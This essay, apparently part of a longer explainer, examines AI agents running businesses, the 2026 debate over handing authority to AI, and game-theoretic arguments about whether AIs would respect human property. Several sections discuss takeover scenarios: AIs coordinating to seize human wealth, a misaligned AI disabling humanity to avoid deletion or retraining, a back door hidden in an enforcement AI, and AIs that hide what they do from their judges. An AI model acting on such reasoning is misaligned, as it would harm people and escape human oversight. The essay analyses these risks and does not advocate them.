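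The newest trial began on 30 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, explains that Andon Labs had three leading models start five businesses each, with $1,000 per business and no human help. The agents had bank accounts, web hosting and email, but they couldn't contact strangers to find customers. They also had to sell something that people couldn't get by asking a chatbot. All 15 businesses lost money. The totals here come from the individual results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*:

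| Model | Sales by its five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing, but it lost the least money because it spent only $65 per business on advertising. Claude's businesses made nearly all the sales, including four by a business called Santa Picked Up, but they spent more than they earned.

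This is weak evidence about what AI can do over a longer period, because plenty of good businesses would also lose money in their first 77 hours. The office shop went from losses to profits within a year. But the trials do show that today's agents are far from the brilliant managers Millidge describes. He worries that AI managers will outwit their owners, but so far it has mostly been people tricking the AI. For example, journalists at the Wall Street Journal persuaded one AI-run vending machine to give away its entire stock.

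People have been willing to give these systems authority anyway. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, AI agents bought and sold employees' real belongings without anyone approving the individual deals. The employees may be more trusting than most people because they work for an AI company, and they were risking much less than a pension.

### AI at the AI companies

AI companies have gone further with their own work. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock-market listing that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September. If human programmers still wrote as much as they used to, the total must have grown more than tenfold, leaving each of them over ten times as much code to check. They may well write less now and spend more time checking.

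This doesn't mean that Claude makes 90% of the decisions. A secretary can type every word of a letter without deciding what it says. But programmers usually leave many small choices to whoever writes the code, and they can only correct the choices they notice.

The same filing says that each version of Claude "directly accelerates development of the next". If AI systems came to design their successors with little supervision, people could lose influence over later systems' goals as well as their actions. Amodei has said that he doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive leading models fully autonomously, but he hasn't said how much of the work people would have to keep doing themselves.

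### The argument of November 2026

In October Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, told an audience at Harvard that the AI industry had a "silent consensus" that machines would replace humans as the main force in society, and urged them to reject it. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people hold this view because they think the change is inevitable, not because they think it is good. He published the lecture in November as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026).

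*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a private conversation with someone building AI at a large company who expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently. He didn't want this, but said it was much better than everyone dying.

The belief that a handover is inevitable could help bring it about, because people who hold that belief have little reason to work on preventing it. Jedlička gives the standard example of a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a bank fails because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money.

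The argument became a public dispute on 25 November. In the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will hand authority to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once the cars are clearly safer than human drivers. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

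Mills also collected Amodei's past remarks. In February he said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He also said that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons to defend themselves if their enemies used them first, which is an example of competition forcing a choice. But he had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

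His rivals took the opposite side, mostly without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written three days earlier that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro.

Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should stay subject to legitimate democratic processes, and compared rule by AI to autocracy, which would be wrong even if it were more efficient. Axios stood by its report. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei.

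The main point made by Anthropic's CEO was that Axios had confused AI governing society with AI completing a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He thinks automating such tasks is often clearly desirable and will save many lives, though society may want to slow or stop some uses to protect jobs or to limit AI's role in building more powerful AI. He accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

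That accusation seems fair, since OpenAI and Meta are also trying to automate as much work as they can. The distinction is useful too. A self-driving car still goes where its passenger wants, and an AI-designed cancer drug still needs a regulator's approval. But an idea in Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* counts as governing. He suggested that AI systems might one day distribute resources according to what they thought made sense to reward in humans, though he added that people's own values could guide the systems.

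The distinction works less well for the pension fund. Each trade is a task with a clear beginning and end, but together the trades of many such funds determine which industries grow and which companies can afford to lobby. Marshall (2026), in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, warns that key decisions across global society could soon pass to machines. A country could reach that point by automating one task at a time, even if it still held elections on schedule, humans still owned every share, and nobody had proposed that AI should govern.

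## Would machines respect the property of humans who produce nothing?

Shares earn their owner money only because other people act on them. A company pays the dividend, and a court sends bailiffs if it doesn't. After full automation, machines would probably do most of that work, and they might also make up most of the police and the army. A family that owned a thousand factories would depend on machines to honour its claim, as would a pensioner who lived on dividends from a public fund, and neither would have any useful work to offer in return.

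### A country to retire in

The economist Robin Hanson gave an optimistic answer in *Prefer law to values* (2009). He had asked his students what sort of robots they would want in future, and most wanted weak, stupid, short-lived robots that were easy to kill. At a workshop around the same time, two dozen experts mostly agreed that robots must above all have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed the main point.

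Hanson compared living with robots to moving abroad. People who have to emigrate want friends, work, cheap goods and little risk of being robbed. They don't look for a country whose inhabitants are short and sickly, or choose one by its answers to surveys about values. Retirees care less about work but just as much about robbery. Hanson argued that humans will be like retirees once robots are far more capable than people. If the robots use the same law among themselves as with humans, income from human property should buy "a comfortable if not central place" in their world.

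A British retiree's flat in Spain is safe partly because the same courts protect Spaniards' flats. Ordinary decency also protects her, as does the British government, which would complain if Spain took the flat. Humans might not have those last two protections among machines, so Hanson's argument depends on machines having their own reasons to apply one law to everyone.

### Why nobody expropriates Alaska

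Guive Assadi offers such a reason in *The case for AI property rights*. (He is chief of staff at Mechanize, whose founders compared future humans to Qatari citizens.) He estimates that everything in Alaska apart from federal property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. Seizing the property would give every other American about $2,900. Assadi thinks they refrain partly out of fellow feeling but mainly out of fear. If the majority could do this to Alaska, people in Wyoming would wonder whether they were next, and people stop building things when they expect to lose them.

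He is describing a *coordination game*, in which each player's best choice depends on what the others choose. Suppose five equally powerful AIs could together take everything humans own. If one tries alone, the other four can stop and punish it, so it does better to respect human property. If four have already joined in, the fifth gains nothing by refusing. Respecting human property and taking it are both stable outcomes, so each AI's choice depends on what it expects the others to do.

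In such games people often settle on a *focal point*, an option that stands out so much that everyone expects the others to choose it. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if they couldn't communicate, and many chose Grand Central Station at noon. Existing property law is a focal point because records already show who owns what. AIs that abandoned it would have to agree on a new division of property, and each would want a larger share.

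This argument doesn't require AIs to like humans or need anything from them. Assadi points out that even people have no strong instinct for property. Hunter-gatherers typically make a skilled hunter share his kill, and have sometimes murdered those who kept refusing. So machines wouldn't need human instincts to respect property, but a group can also settle on a very different rule, as hunter-gatherers did.

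How afraid would the AIs have to be? Suppose humans own a fraction *h* of all wealth, AIs own the rest, and a seizure would be cheap. Taking everything would raise the AIs' wealth from 1 − h to 1. If it also gave each AI an additional chance *p* of losing everything later, it would pay on average only if

1 − p > 1 − h, which means p < h.

A better-than-even chance of having their own property seized next would be needed to deter the AIs if humans owned half of everything, but a 1% chance would be enough if humans owned 1%. Likewise, seizing 1% of wealth isn't worthwhile if the economic damage shrinks the total by more than 1%. Humans might therefore be safer after they had lost most of their share. Mowshowitz similarly thinks AIs might join forces to take human property if humans weren't losing their wealth fast enough.

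### Who would fear being next?

The weak point of Assadi's argument is *p*, because an AI that does useful work may not consider itself similar to an idle human. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an episode of his podcast, Daniel Filan objected that the AIs could cut out everyone who produces nothing. Assadi replied that today's useful AI will be obsolete once better ones arrive and will then live on its savings, as humans do, so it won't want a rule that lets others take the property of the idle.

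That reply assumes that progress continues and that old AIs can't upgrade themselves. Assadi also argued that AIs that never expect to become obsolete would have a reason not to rob humans, because weaker AIs might fear the same treatment and go on strike or demand higher pay. Filan answered that the strongest AIs could seize the weaker ones' computers and run copies of themselves on them, an option that human conquerors never had. Assadi thought the weaker AIs might destroy the computers first.

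An earlier essay, *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, explains why a conspiracy would be hard to organise. Law works as a promise by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack. Anyone planning a seizure has to recruit members who hold most of the group's power, and each member they approach has a reason to report them. The essay adds that this would work even if humans had no power, as long as the powerful were numerous enough to keep one another in check.

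### Three ways the argument could fail

Assadi names three arrangements that could replace the existing system of property. One is a single dominant AI. Nothing would stop it from taking everything, because it would have nobody to fear and no trading partners to scare away.

Such an AI might emerge if software began to improve itself very quickly. Whether that happens depends on *r*, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time total research effort doubles. Suppose AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If *r* is 2, each doubling of total research effort takes half as long as the one before, and progress explodes. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes about 40% longer, and progress slows. Assadi thinks there is about an even chance that *r* has recently been above 1, but he expects it to be lower when AIs can't add chips or gather new data from the world.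 He puts the chance of an explosion at 5% to 10%.

Otherwise he expects AI to gain power gradually, because its abilities are so uneven. When he wrote, around the end of 2025, leading models beat most professional programmers in contests but weren't ready to replace junior developers. A machine with such gaps has to work with people under human law, and by the time the gaps close, that law will be the system everyone knows. But AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so the programming gap has narrowed a lot in a year. Machines may have less time to get used to human law than he supposed, and several American states have meanwhile barred them from becoming legal persons.

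The next possibility is that only AIs that are superhuman at coordinating would have property rights. Agents that could act as one wouldn't need property rights to keep the peace among themselves. Assadi doubts that AIs will ever coordinate this well, because even perfectly rational agents have secrets and struggle to bind their future selves. AIs might jointly build a "treaty bot", an AI that enforces an agreement, but one of them could hide a back door in it.

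He also denies that those who coordinate better will necessarily rob those who coordinate worse. Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet it doesn't take his ice cream. But a state stronger than either of them protects the seller, and in an automated society, the machines that resembled Amazon might also run the state.

Filan offered pigs as a counterexample. Pigs plainly don't want to die, but people eat them without worrying that a future AI will do the same to humans. Assadi answered that pigs take no part in any system of mutual respect, and that most people have never thought about what AIs might learn from their example, whereas AIs would certainly have thought about their own successors.

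The remaining possibility, that only AIs have property rights, seems the most dangerous. If AIs rob humans because they are human, no AI has to worry about being next. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* warns that such a clear line can make a seizure look like a special case that will go no further. *p* would then be close to zero, and even a 1% human share would be worth taking.

Assadi replies that most natural divisions between groups don't lead to war, and that companies staffed by both humans and AIs would blur the division between the two. Denying AIs any rights would sharpen it. He notes that slave revolts have often ended in indiscriminate killing, as in Haiti in 1804, when the new ruler ordered the deaths of the remaining French. The earlier essay also recommends a single law for everyone, many kinds of robots, and many friendships and business ties between robots and humans. That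 is good advice, but full automation would create another division that is harder to blur, between owners who work and owners who don't, and nearly all the humans would be among those who don't.

One drawback of giving AIs property is that if they could keep their wages, companies would only want to build AIs that willingly repaid the expense of training them. Assadi counts this as an advantage, since it rewards companies for solving alignment. Filan pointed out that a company able to do that could probably align its AI to do anything else it wanted, which would make property rights much less important. Assadi expects the first such AIs to be easy to align but thinks later generations will drift, so law will have to take over where alignment fails. He also expects AIs to end up with most of the world's property whatever people do.

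Respect for property could break down even if it suits nearly everyone. Filan imagined that each AI had a 0.5% chance of seizing some human property, and that one seizure made others more likely. With 100 independent AIs, there is a 39% chance that at least one would seize property. Assadi found this "somewhat concerning" but hoped the other AIs would punish the first offender. He puts the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5% to 10% if people follow his advice, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

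### What happened when the strong took property

Critics think this argument trusts property too much. Mowshowitz's *Dos Capital* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky compares relying on human property law to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea. *Dos Capital* also quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, as saying that property has not historically survived changes of this size. Mowshowitz adds that the strong have commonly seized the wealth of rich but powerless groups while respecting one another's.

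Assadi's main evidence that seizing property damages an economy is War Communism. Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks took over Russian industry without compensation, seized peasants' crops and banned private trade. He told Filan that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, while Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60% of their people. Alec Nove's standard economic history of the Soviet Union gives a similar figure for industry, putting large-scale industrial output in 1921 at about a fifth of its 1913 level.

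But Russia was also fighting a civil war, and for long periods the Bolsheviks had lost their main sources of coal and oil. The economic historians Andrei Markevich and Mark Harrison reconstructed Russia's national income for these years and found that the economy had done better in the world war than earlier scholars thought, and correspondingly worse in the civil war. That timing fits Assadi's account, but we can't tell from it how much of the damage came from the seizures and how much from the fighting. Output recovered after 1921, when Lenin replaced the crop seizures with a tax and allowed private trade again, though peace helped too.

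War Communism also differs from this case because the Bolsheviks robbed the people who did the work. Peasants sowed less when they expected soldiers to take the harvest. Robbing people who produce nothing wouldn't reduce output in that way.

Henry VIII came closer to doing that. Between 1536 and 1540 he closed England's monasteries, took their land and sold much of it to the gentry. Most of the monks received pensions. Other landowners kept investing, and the buyers had a strong interest in defending the new arrangement. The economists Leander Heldring, James Robinson and Sebastian Vollmer found that parishes where monasteries had owned land later had more productive farms and more industry than others. After the Second World War, Japan's government made landlords sell their fields to it cheaply for resale to tenants, and inflation soon made the payments almost worthless. Two decades of very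 rapid growth followed.

In Portugal, by contrast, debts and contracts spread the damage from confiscation far beyond the victims. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, quote the historian Pieter Emmer on how the Inquisition seized the assets of merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. Lenders could not recover loans to merchants in the Inquisition's prisons, so foreigners became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchant. Humans whose shares backed loans between AIs might therefore be safer than humans who owned an estate with no such ties.

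The Cherokee are a harder case for Assadi, because they did produce things. By the late 1820s they had prosperous farms, a written constitution and a newspaper, and treaties with the United States guaranteed their land. Georgia gave the land to white settlers by lottery anyway, President Andrew Jackson declined to protect it, and soldiers drove out about 16,000 people in 1838, thousands of whom died. Assadi calls this irrational, because it gave other tribes good reason to distrust American promises, which made later wars more costly. He contrasts the removal with Thomas Jefferson's policy of encouraging tribes to take up modern farming and give up the land they no longer needed.

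Historians see less of a contrast. Anthony Wallace's *Jefferson and the Indians* traces the later removals back to Jefferson, whose government promised Georgia in 1802 to end Native claims to land in the state. Jefferson also suggested letting influential Native Americans run up debts so that they would have to sell land. Claudio Saunt's *Unworthy Republic* describes how planters and Northern investors profited from the removals. The policy may have been costly for the country while enriching the people who pushed for it. Other tribes feared being next, as Assadi's argument predicts, but they were too weak to stop the removals, and the white landowners who could have done so weren't afraid for their own land.

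Assadi accepts Tasmania as the most plausible case in which it was rational for colonists to take everything. He attributes this to an enormous gap in technology and the lack of a shared legal system, and says there was no Tasmanian authority to negotiate with. The historian Henry Reynolds disputes the last point, arguing that survivors of the war of the 1820s agreed to move to Flinders Island on terms that the colonial government then broke. Many died there of disease, though descendants of other Aboriginal survivors still live in Tasmania. The colonists went on buying and selling the land under English law.

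As Assadi says, conquerors have rarely taken everything. Some Indian princes kept their land throughout British rule, and Aztec royalty became Spanish nobility. After the Mongols invaded China, their adviser Yelü Chucai is supposed to have talked them out of turning it into pasture by pointing out that they could tax the farmers. That argument would not have protected people who produced nothing to tax.

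So history supports Assadi when the victims did useful work or had many ties to other owners, and his critics when the victims were clearly separate from everyone with the power to object.

### Could trade keep the peace?

Salib and Goldstein, a lawyer and a philosopher, also want AIs to have property rights, but their argument relies on trade rather than fear. They imagine a misaligned AI that is roughly as capable as people and whose owner can delete or retrain it at will. The AI therefore has a reason to disable humanity first, and humans know this. The table gives illustrative payoffs for each side, with the AIs' first.

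| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

An attack by humans could just mean deleting the AI. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does: it gets 1,000 instead of 0 if the other attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other doesn't. Both therefore attack and get 1,000, although each would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

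Ordinary contracts have a better chance of preventing conflict between humans and AIs than a contract not to attack or a law against deleting AIs, because both sides gain from trading. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for some computing time. If either side cheated, the sum at stake would be small enough for a court to handle. The AI would also need the right to own what it earned and to sue anyone who damaged it. A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because the loser would have no court left to complain to. Humans might repeal a law against deleting AIs, because keeping it would require them to give something up.

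Suppose each deal is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 deals each has gained 5,001, more than a surprise attack would have brought:

| | Humans attack | Humans keep trading |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| AIs keep trading | 0 and 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Each side still does best to attack if the other attacks, but it now does best to trade if the other trades. The dilemma has become a coordination game like Assadi's, and legal rights for AIs could be the focal point that lets each side predict what the other will do.

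The result depends on patience. Salib and Goldstein say that players who cared less about the future would generally just need more deals, but this is true only up to a point. If each deal counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series of them is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001, or 3,000, and a surprise attack is worth more. For trading to be worth more than attacking, the loss of value has to stay below 0.06% per deal.

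To prevent an attack by either side, trade must also have no foreseeable end. An AI that expected humans to run out of things to sell could trade until then and attack afterwards, and humans who foresaw this would have a reason to attack first. Full automation brings that end closer. Humans could still sell their land and minerals, but only once. Renting out the land wouldn't protect them either, because an AI that seized it could use it without paying rent.

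Human work might keep some value through comparative advantage. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers. If it is short of chips, it may hire people to maintain its servers so that it can use every chip for mathematics. But if it is short of energy, people are using up what it needs, and it would do better to take the power stations. Even a shortage of chips might not keep human work valuable for long if robots that needed few chips could do the same maintenance. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would stop protecting humans once humans had nothing to trade, while Assadi designed his argument for that situation.

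Humans with nothing to sell might still keep some property if fighting them would destroy resources. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war between humans and AIs would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each would expect to end up with 40%, so both would accept any settlement that gave them more. If the AIs had a 99% chance of winning, they would expect about 79% and humans about 0.8%, and a settlement could leave humans with anything from 0.8% to 21%. That range shrinks as the expected damage from a war falls. A seizure that was quick, bloodless and certain to succeed would leave humans with no bargaining power.

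### A little sunlight

In *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, Yudkowsky argues that the size of the solar system wouldn't lead superintelligent machines to leave Earth alone, although some enthusiasts for rapid AI progress expect it to. Suppose machines surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, known as a Dyson shell. Earth intercepts about 0.000000045% of the Sun's light, so leaving a gap for it would reduce the machines' income by about that fraction. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but he would refuse because he has no reason to agree. Offering to pay for the sunlight wouldn't help if the machines could get whatever humans were selling more cheaply elsewhere.

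A common reply, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has made in similar debates, is that even very slight concern for humans could be enough, because sparing them would take so little of the machines' wealth. Arnault does give money to things he cares about. In 2019 his family and company pledged €200 million to rebuild Notre-Dame, more than two million times the $77. Machines that had learned from human writing might well have picked up some slight concern for people. If they also respected one another's property, most of them wouldn't need to care about humans at all, because among two billion equally rich AIs, one that cared only about humans could pay for Earth's sunlight by itself.

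But Arnault gave his money to a cathedral, not to a stranger who had asked for $77. A machine could care slightly about thousands of things but not about humans, or it could settle for keeping a few hundred people in a reserve. Sparing humanity might also require machines to give up far more than the sunlight. Filan suspects that early AIs would want to kill people mainly to stop them from building rival AIs or getting in the way, and slight concern for humans might not outweigh that danger.

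Slight concern for humans would also do much more to protect their survival than their wealth. Giving humans 1% of the machines' income would mean giving up more than 20 million times as much as leaving them Earth's sunlight. Machines that cared just enough to spare Earth could still ignore a human's deed to a galaxy. Humans might therefore need only a little goodwill to live alongside machines, but to be very wealthy they would need the machines to have a strong reason to respect property, such as the fear Assadi describes of being the next to lose it.

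## Would humans live well as a small part of a machine economy?

If machines came to own most of the wealth and make most of the decisions, but obeyed the law, nobody would seize anyone's house or pension. Humans might lose power only relative to machines, or their loss might become absolute if they could no longer afford food, homes and energy. Kulveit and colleagues warn that general prosperity might hide a relative loss, and that an absolute one could happen even while the economy boomed.

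*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of loss. *Incapacitation* is losing the means to build a good life, and *disenfranchisement* is losing influence over the direction of civilisation. A comfortable retiree in a machine-led society would be disenfranchised but not incapacitated.

### A shrinking share of a growing economy

If the economy grows by 30% a year and the human share of income shrinks by 5% a year, human income changes each year by a factor of 1.30 × 0.95 = 1.235. It therefore grows by 23.5% a year. If the number of people stays the same:

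| Years from now | Size of the economy | Human share of income | Income per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 times | 60% | 8 times |
| 20 | 190 times | 36% | 68 times |
| 50 | 498,000 times | 8% | 38,000 times |

After 20 years the average person is almost rich enough to run a yacht, although machines already receive most of the income.

This depends on very fast growth. If the economy grew by only 3% a year, the same 5% loss of share would make human income fall by about 2% a year and halve in 32 years.

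Growth of 30% a year also can't last forever on one planet. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate that AI could raise the growth of electricity use from 3% to 15% a year, and that we would then reach the Earth's energy limits within decades. People now use about a nine-thousandth as much energy as the Earth receives in sunlight. If total energy use grew by 15% a year, it would equal that sunlight in about 65 years, or in about 35 years at 30%. Greater efficiency could let output grow for longer.

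Suppose growth stopped after 35 years but the human share kept shrinking by 5% a year. Human income would have risen about 1,600-fold by the time growth stopped. It would then take another 144 years to fall back to today's level, so several generations would live in luxury first.

### What would the money buy?

An average income can be misleading when some prices fall and others soar. If humans and machines spend the same fraction of their income on land, humans can afford a share of the world's land equal to their share of income, no matter how fast the economy grows. The world has 1.8 hectares of land per person, so with 8% of income, people could afford about 0.14 hectares each. Farmers now use about 0.2 hectares of cropland to feed each person, and about twice as much pasture. Better farming could probably close that gap, but without it, people could be 38,000 times richer on paper and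 still be short of land.

Machines might compete with people for farmland. A hectare of wheat might bring in $800 a year, while a hectare of solar panels might generate $27,000 worth of electricity. At present, the cost of the panels uses up most of that. If robots made panels for a tenth of the price, and machines' demand kept electricity expensive, a solar company could outbid any wheat farmer for land. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the worst case, in which machines cover region after region with panels and most people eventually starve. That seems unlikely while deserts are still empty, and hungry people would pay far more for wheat than they do now, but only as much as their incomes allowed.

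Kulveit and colleagues add that other things might be very cheap at the same time, such as virtual worlds full of AI characters or drugs that make people feel content. A person could therefore have unlimited entertainment but be unable to afford food.

Official statistics might not show the problem. Suppose people spend 80% of their budget on manufactured goods, which become 20% cheaper in a year, and 20% on food and rent, which become 30% more expensive. The average price falls by 10%. A government that linked its basic income to average prices would then cut the payment by 10%, even though food and rent had risen sharply. The poorest would suffer most, because they spend the largest share of their budget on both.

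### Korinek's model

Before the Industrial Revolution, a growing population competed for a fixed amount of land. Anton Korinek explains in NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI* that land was therefore valuable and human labour was not. The economist Thomas Malthus thought that population would always grow until most people could barely feed themselves.

Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, asks what would happen if machines could multiply too. In his model, people and machines both use resources. As he put it in an article from the Darden School of Business, "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity". Both also supply work, and the number of each grows when they get more than they need for upkeep and shrinks when they get less.

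In the simplest version, output is

Y = Tᵅ (AₕLₕ + AₘLₘ)^(1 − α).

T is something in fixed supply, such as land or energy, and α is the share of income that goes to its owners. Lₕ and Lₘ are the numbers of humans and machines, and Aₕ and Aₘ are the amounts of work one human and one machine can do. Human and machine work add together, as in Restrepo's formula.

Let sₕ and sₘ be the upkeep of one human and one machine. If people own the land and add machines as long as a machine's work covers its upkeep, the human wage settles at whatever it costs to run enough machines to do the same work. People who live on wages alone therefore fall below subsistence when

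Aₘ ÷ sₘ > Aₕ ÷ sₕ,

which means that machines do more work per dollar of upkeep than people do. Say a person needs $5,000 a year to survive, and a machine can do the same work for $1,000. The person can then earn only $1,000 and needs another $4,000 from somewhere else.

Land could provide it. The table assumes that half of all income goes to landowners.

| Work per dollar of upkeep, machines compared with people | Human wage, compared with subsistence | Total income from land, compared with the first row |
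|---|---|---|
| The same | 100% | 1 times |
| 2 times | 50% | 2 times |
| 10 times | 10% | 10 times |
| 100 times | 1% | 100 times |

So better machines impoverish people who live on wages and enrich people who own land. At one extreme of Korinek's model, humans own everything and collect all the rent. The machines could be legally free but would have no money. At the other extreme, machines own everything and produce only for one another. Korinek rejects the idea that an economy will always need humans as customers.

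He concludes that if machines keep improving, human wages and the human population will both shrink towards zero, with three exceptions:

- Humans keep all the property.
- Machines have no use for the land and other fixed resources that people live on.
- Human work remains essential for making something that machines need.

Full automation rules out the last exception. The first looks very demanding, but by the formula above, people could do well with much less than it requires. If machines became ten times as efficient, humans who had kept only a tenth of the land would earn as much from it as all the land earned before. The danger is that humans will keep selling their land.

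Human landowners might well sell their land to machines. If a machine expects to earn more from a field than any farmer could, it will offer more than the field is worth to its owner, and an owner with only a few decades to live has good reason to take the money and enjoy it. The human population could then decline without a famine, because couples who can't afford room for children may have fewer of them.

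The model doesn't include charity or taxes, and it describes the economy's final state but not how long the economy takes to reach it. Even if Korinek is right about the final state, people might have centuries to avoid it.

### What could people hold on to?

*Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) lists three remedies. Governments could pay everyone a regular subsistence income, steer technology in directions that help people, or create a "human reservation" by giving people property with restrictions attached.

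A subsistence income would have to follow the price of what people need, not average prices. A simple way to do that would be for the government to promise everyone a set amount of food, energy and living space instead of money. That would protect people from rising prices for as long as the government kept its promise.

A reservation could consist of farmland, water and energy rights that people could use but not sell to machines. Setting aside 0.2 hectares of cropland for each person would take about a ninth of the world's land. A household that owned the land that fed it could still eat if machines bid up the price of other farmland. Shares in robot companies offer weaker protection, because their dividends might rise more slowly than the price of food.

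American history suggests that the restriction on selling would be essential. In 1887 Congress began dividing the shared lands of Native American tribes into private plots, most of which the owners could sell after 25 years. By 1934, when Congress ended the policy, tribal land had shrunk from about 138 million acres to 48 million. The government had sold much of the lost land as "surplus", and many families had sold their plots or lost them over unpaid taxes.

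Such a rule would be unpopular with owners who wanted to sell, and a 99-year lease might have the same effect as a sale. The rule also wouldn't help people who had no land to begin with, unless a government bought some and gave it to them.

### Would helpful machines stay helpful?

People might need less protection if machines kept doing useful things for them. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask whether competition among AI systems would favour those that help people. In their model, some AIs use part of their resources to serve people, while others use everything to copy themselves. The AIs that only copy themselves multiply faster, and if a healthier, richer human population supports every kind of AI equally, the helpful ones gain no advantage over the others by helping.

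But AIs that share the same software or data centres can also fail together, and people can choose which of them to restore. Suppose a selfish family of AIs grows by 30% a year and a helpful one by 27%. Every ten years, a failure hits both families. Only 10% of the selfish family survives, but people rescue enough of the helpful one to keep half of it. After ten years, the helpful family is 5.5 times its original size and the selfish one only 1.4 times. If the AIs learn to repair themselves, so that half of each family survives, the selfish one grows to 6.9 times its original size over the same period and pulls ahead.

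Lo and Zhao find that even when competition favours some helpfulness in AIs, it may not favour enough of it for humans to survive. People may also stop checking which AIs deserve help, because checking takes effort and everyone enjoys the benefits whether or not they check. Punishing unhelpful AIs works up to a point, but if people can't judge AIs accurately, very harsh penalties favour those that are good at hiding what they do.

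The model suggests that being useful to machines, or at least being able to switch them back on, protects people, and that they would lose this protection as machines became more independent. It doesn't establish how likely any of this is.

### Moravec's retirement

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was much more optimistic about machines supporting people. He described this future in *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) and at length in his 1998 book *Robot*. He expected robots to take over nearly all work, and governments to tax robot companies to fund pensions and lower the retirement age in stages until it reached birth. He called the result "the long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race".

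Moravec told the artist Dike Blair in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* that he favoured redistribution despite his "free-market reflexes", because there was no point in giving people strong incentives to work when they couldn't match the machines.

In this future only humans vote, and their main political task is to protect their pensions. The machines are far cleverer than people but want to obey, because their designers have built corporate law into their motives. If one company goes wrong, the others are bound to stop it. High taxes on Earth push the largest and most dangerous projects into space.

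In Moravec's scenario, people may become machines if they give up their votes, their pensions and the right to live on Earth. In return they get enough money to set up a home in space. He calls them "Exes", a term that also covers companies that have lost their parent firms on Earth. Exes can redesign themselves however they like, and those that fall behind are likely to be eaten by their neighbours.

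*Robots* (1999), The Futurist's review of the book, describes its companies as owned "only nominally by people" and notes Moravec's suggestion that humans might end up like animals in a nature preserve, or pets. His plan also has a weakness, which he partly acknowledges. Companies competing for customers would learn to predict and influence people "like adults redirecting toddlers". Those customers are also the voters who set the companies' taxes, so the companies might use the same influence to get their taxes cut.

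The retirement might not last either. In an excerpt printed with Blair's interview, Moravec imagines a bubble of computing machinery that spreads through space and absorbs living worlds. Their inhabitants would carry on as simulations without noticing.

### Hanson's Age of Em

Robin Hanson, who compared humans among robots to retirees abroad, describes a future in *The Age of Em* (2016) in which the first machines to match people are *ems*, copies of particular human brains running on computers. Once a company has trained one em to do a job, it can make a million copies. Wages then fall until they barely cover the cost of running an em.

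Hanson told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that ordinary humans would all have to retire, but that collectively they would be rich and quickly get richer. Ems would crowd into a few dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans, "at least for a while".

In a talk, Hanson suggested that the economy might double every month. At that rate, $10,000 that grew with the economy would become about $41 million in a year. Someone who had invested nothing would still have nothing, even if humans collectively had become rich. If a parliament took a year to agree on a basic income, the economy would grow more than 4,000-fold in that time.

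| | Moravec | Hanson |
|---|---|---|
| What do humans live on? | Pensions paid from taxes on robot companies | Returns on their own investments |
| Who might be left out? | People whose governments fail to tax the companies | People who own nothing |
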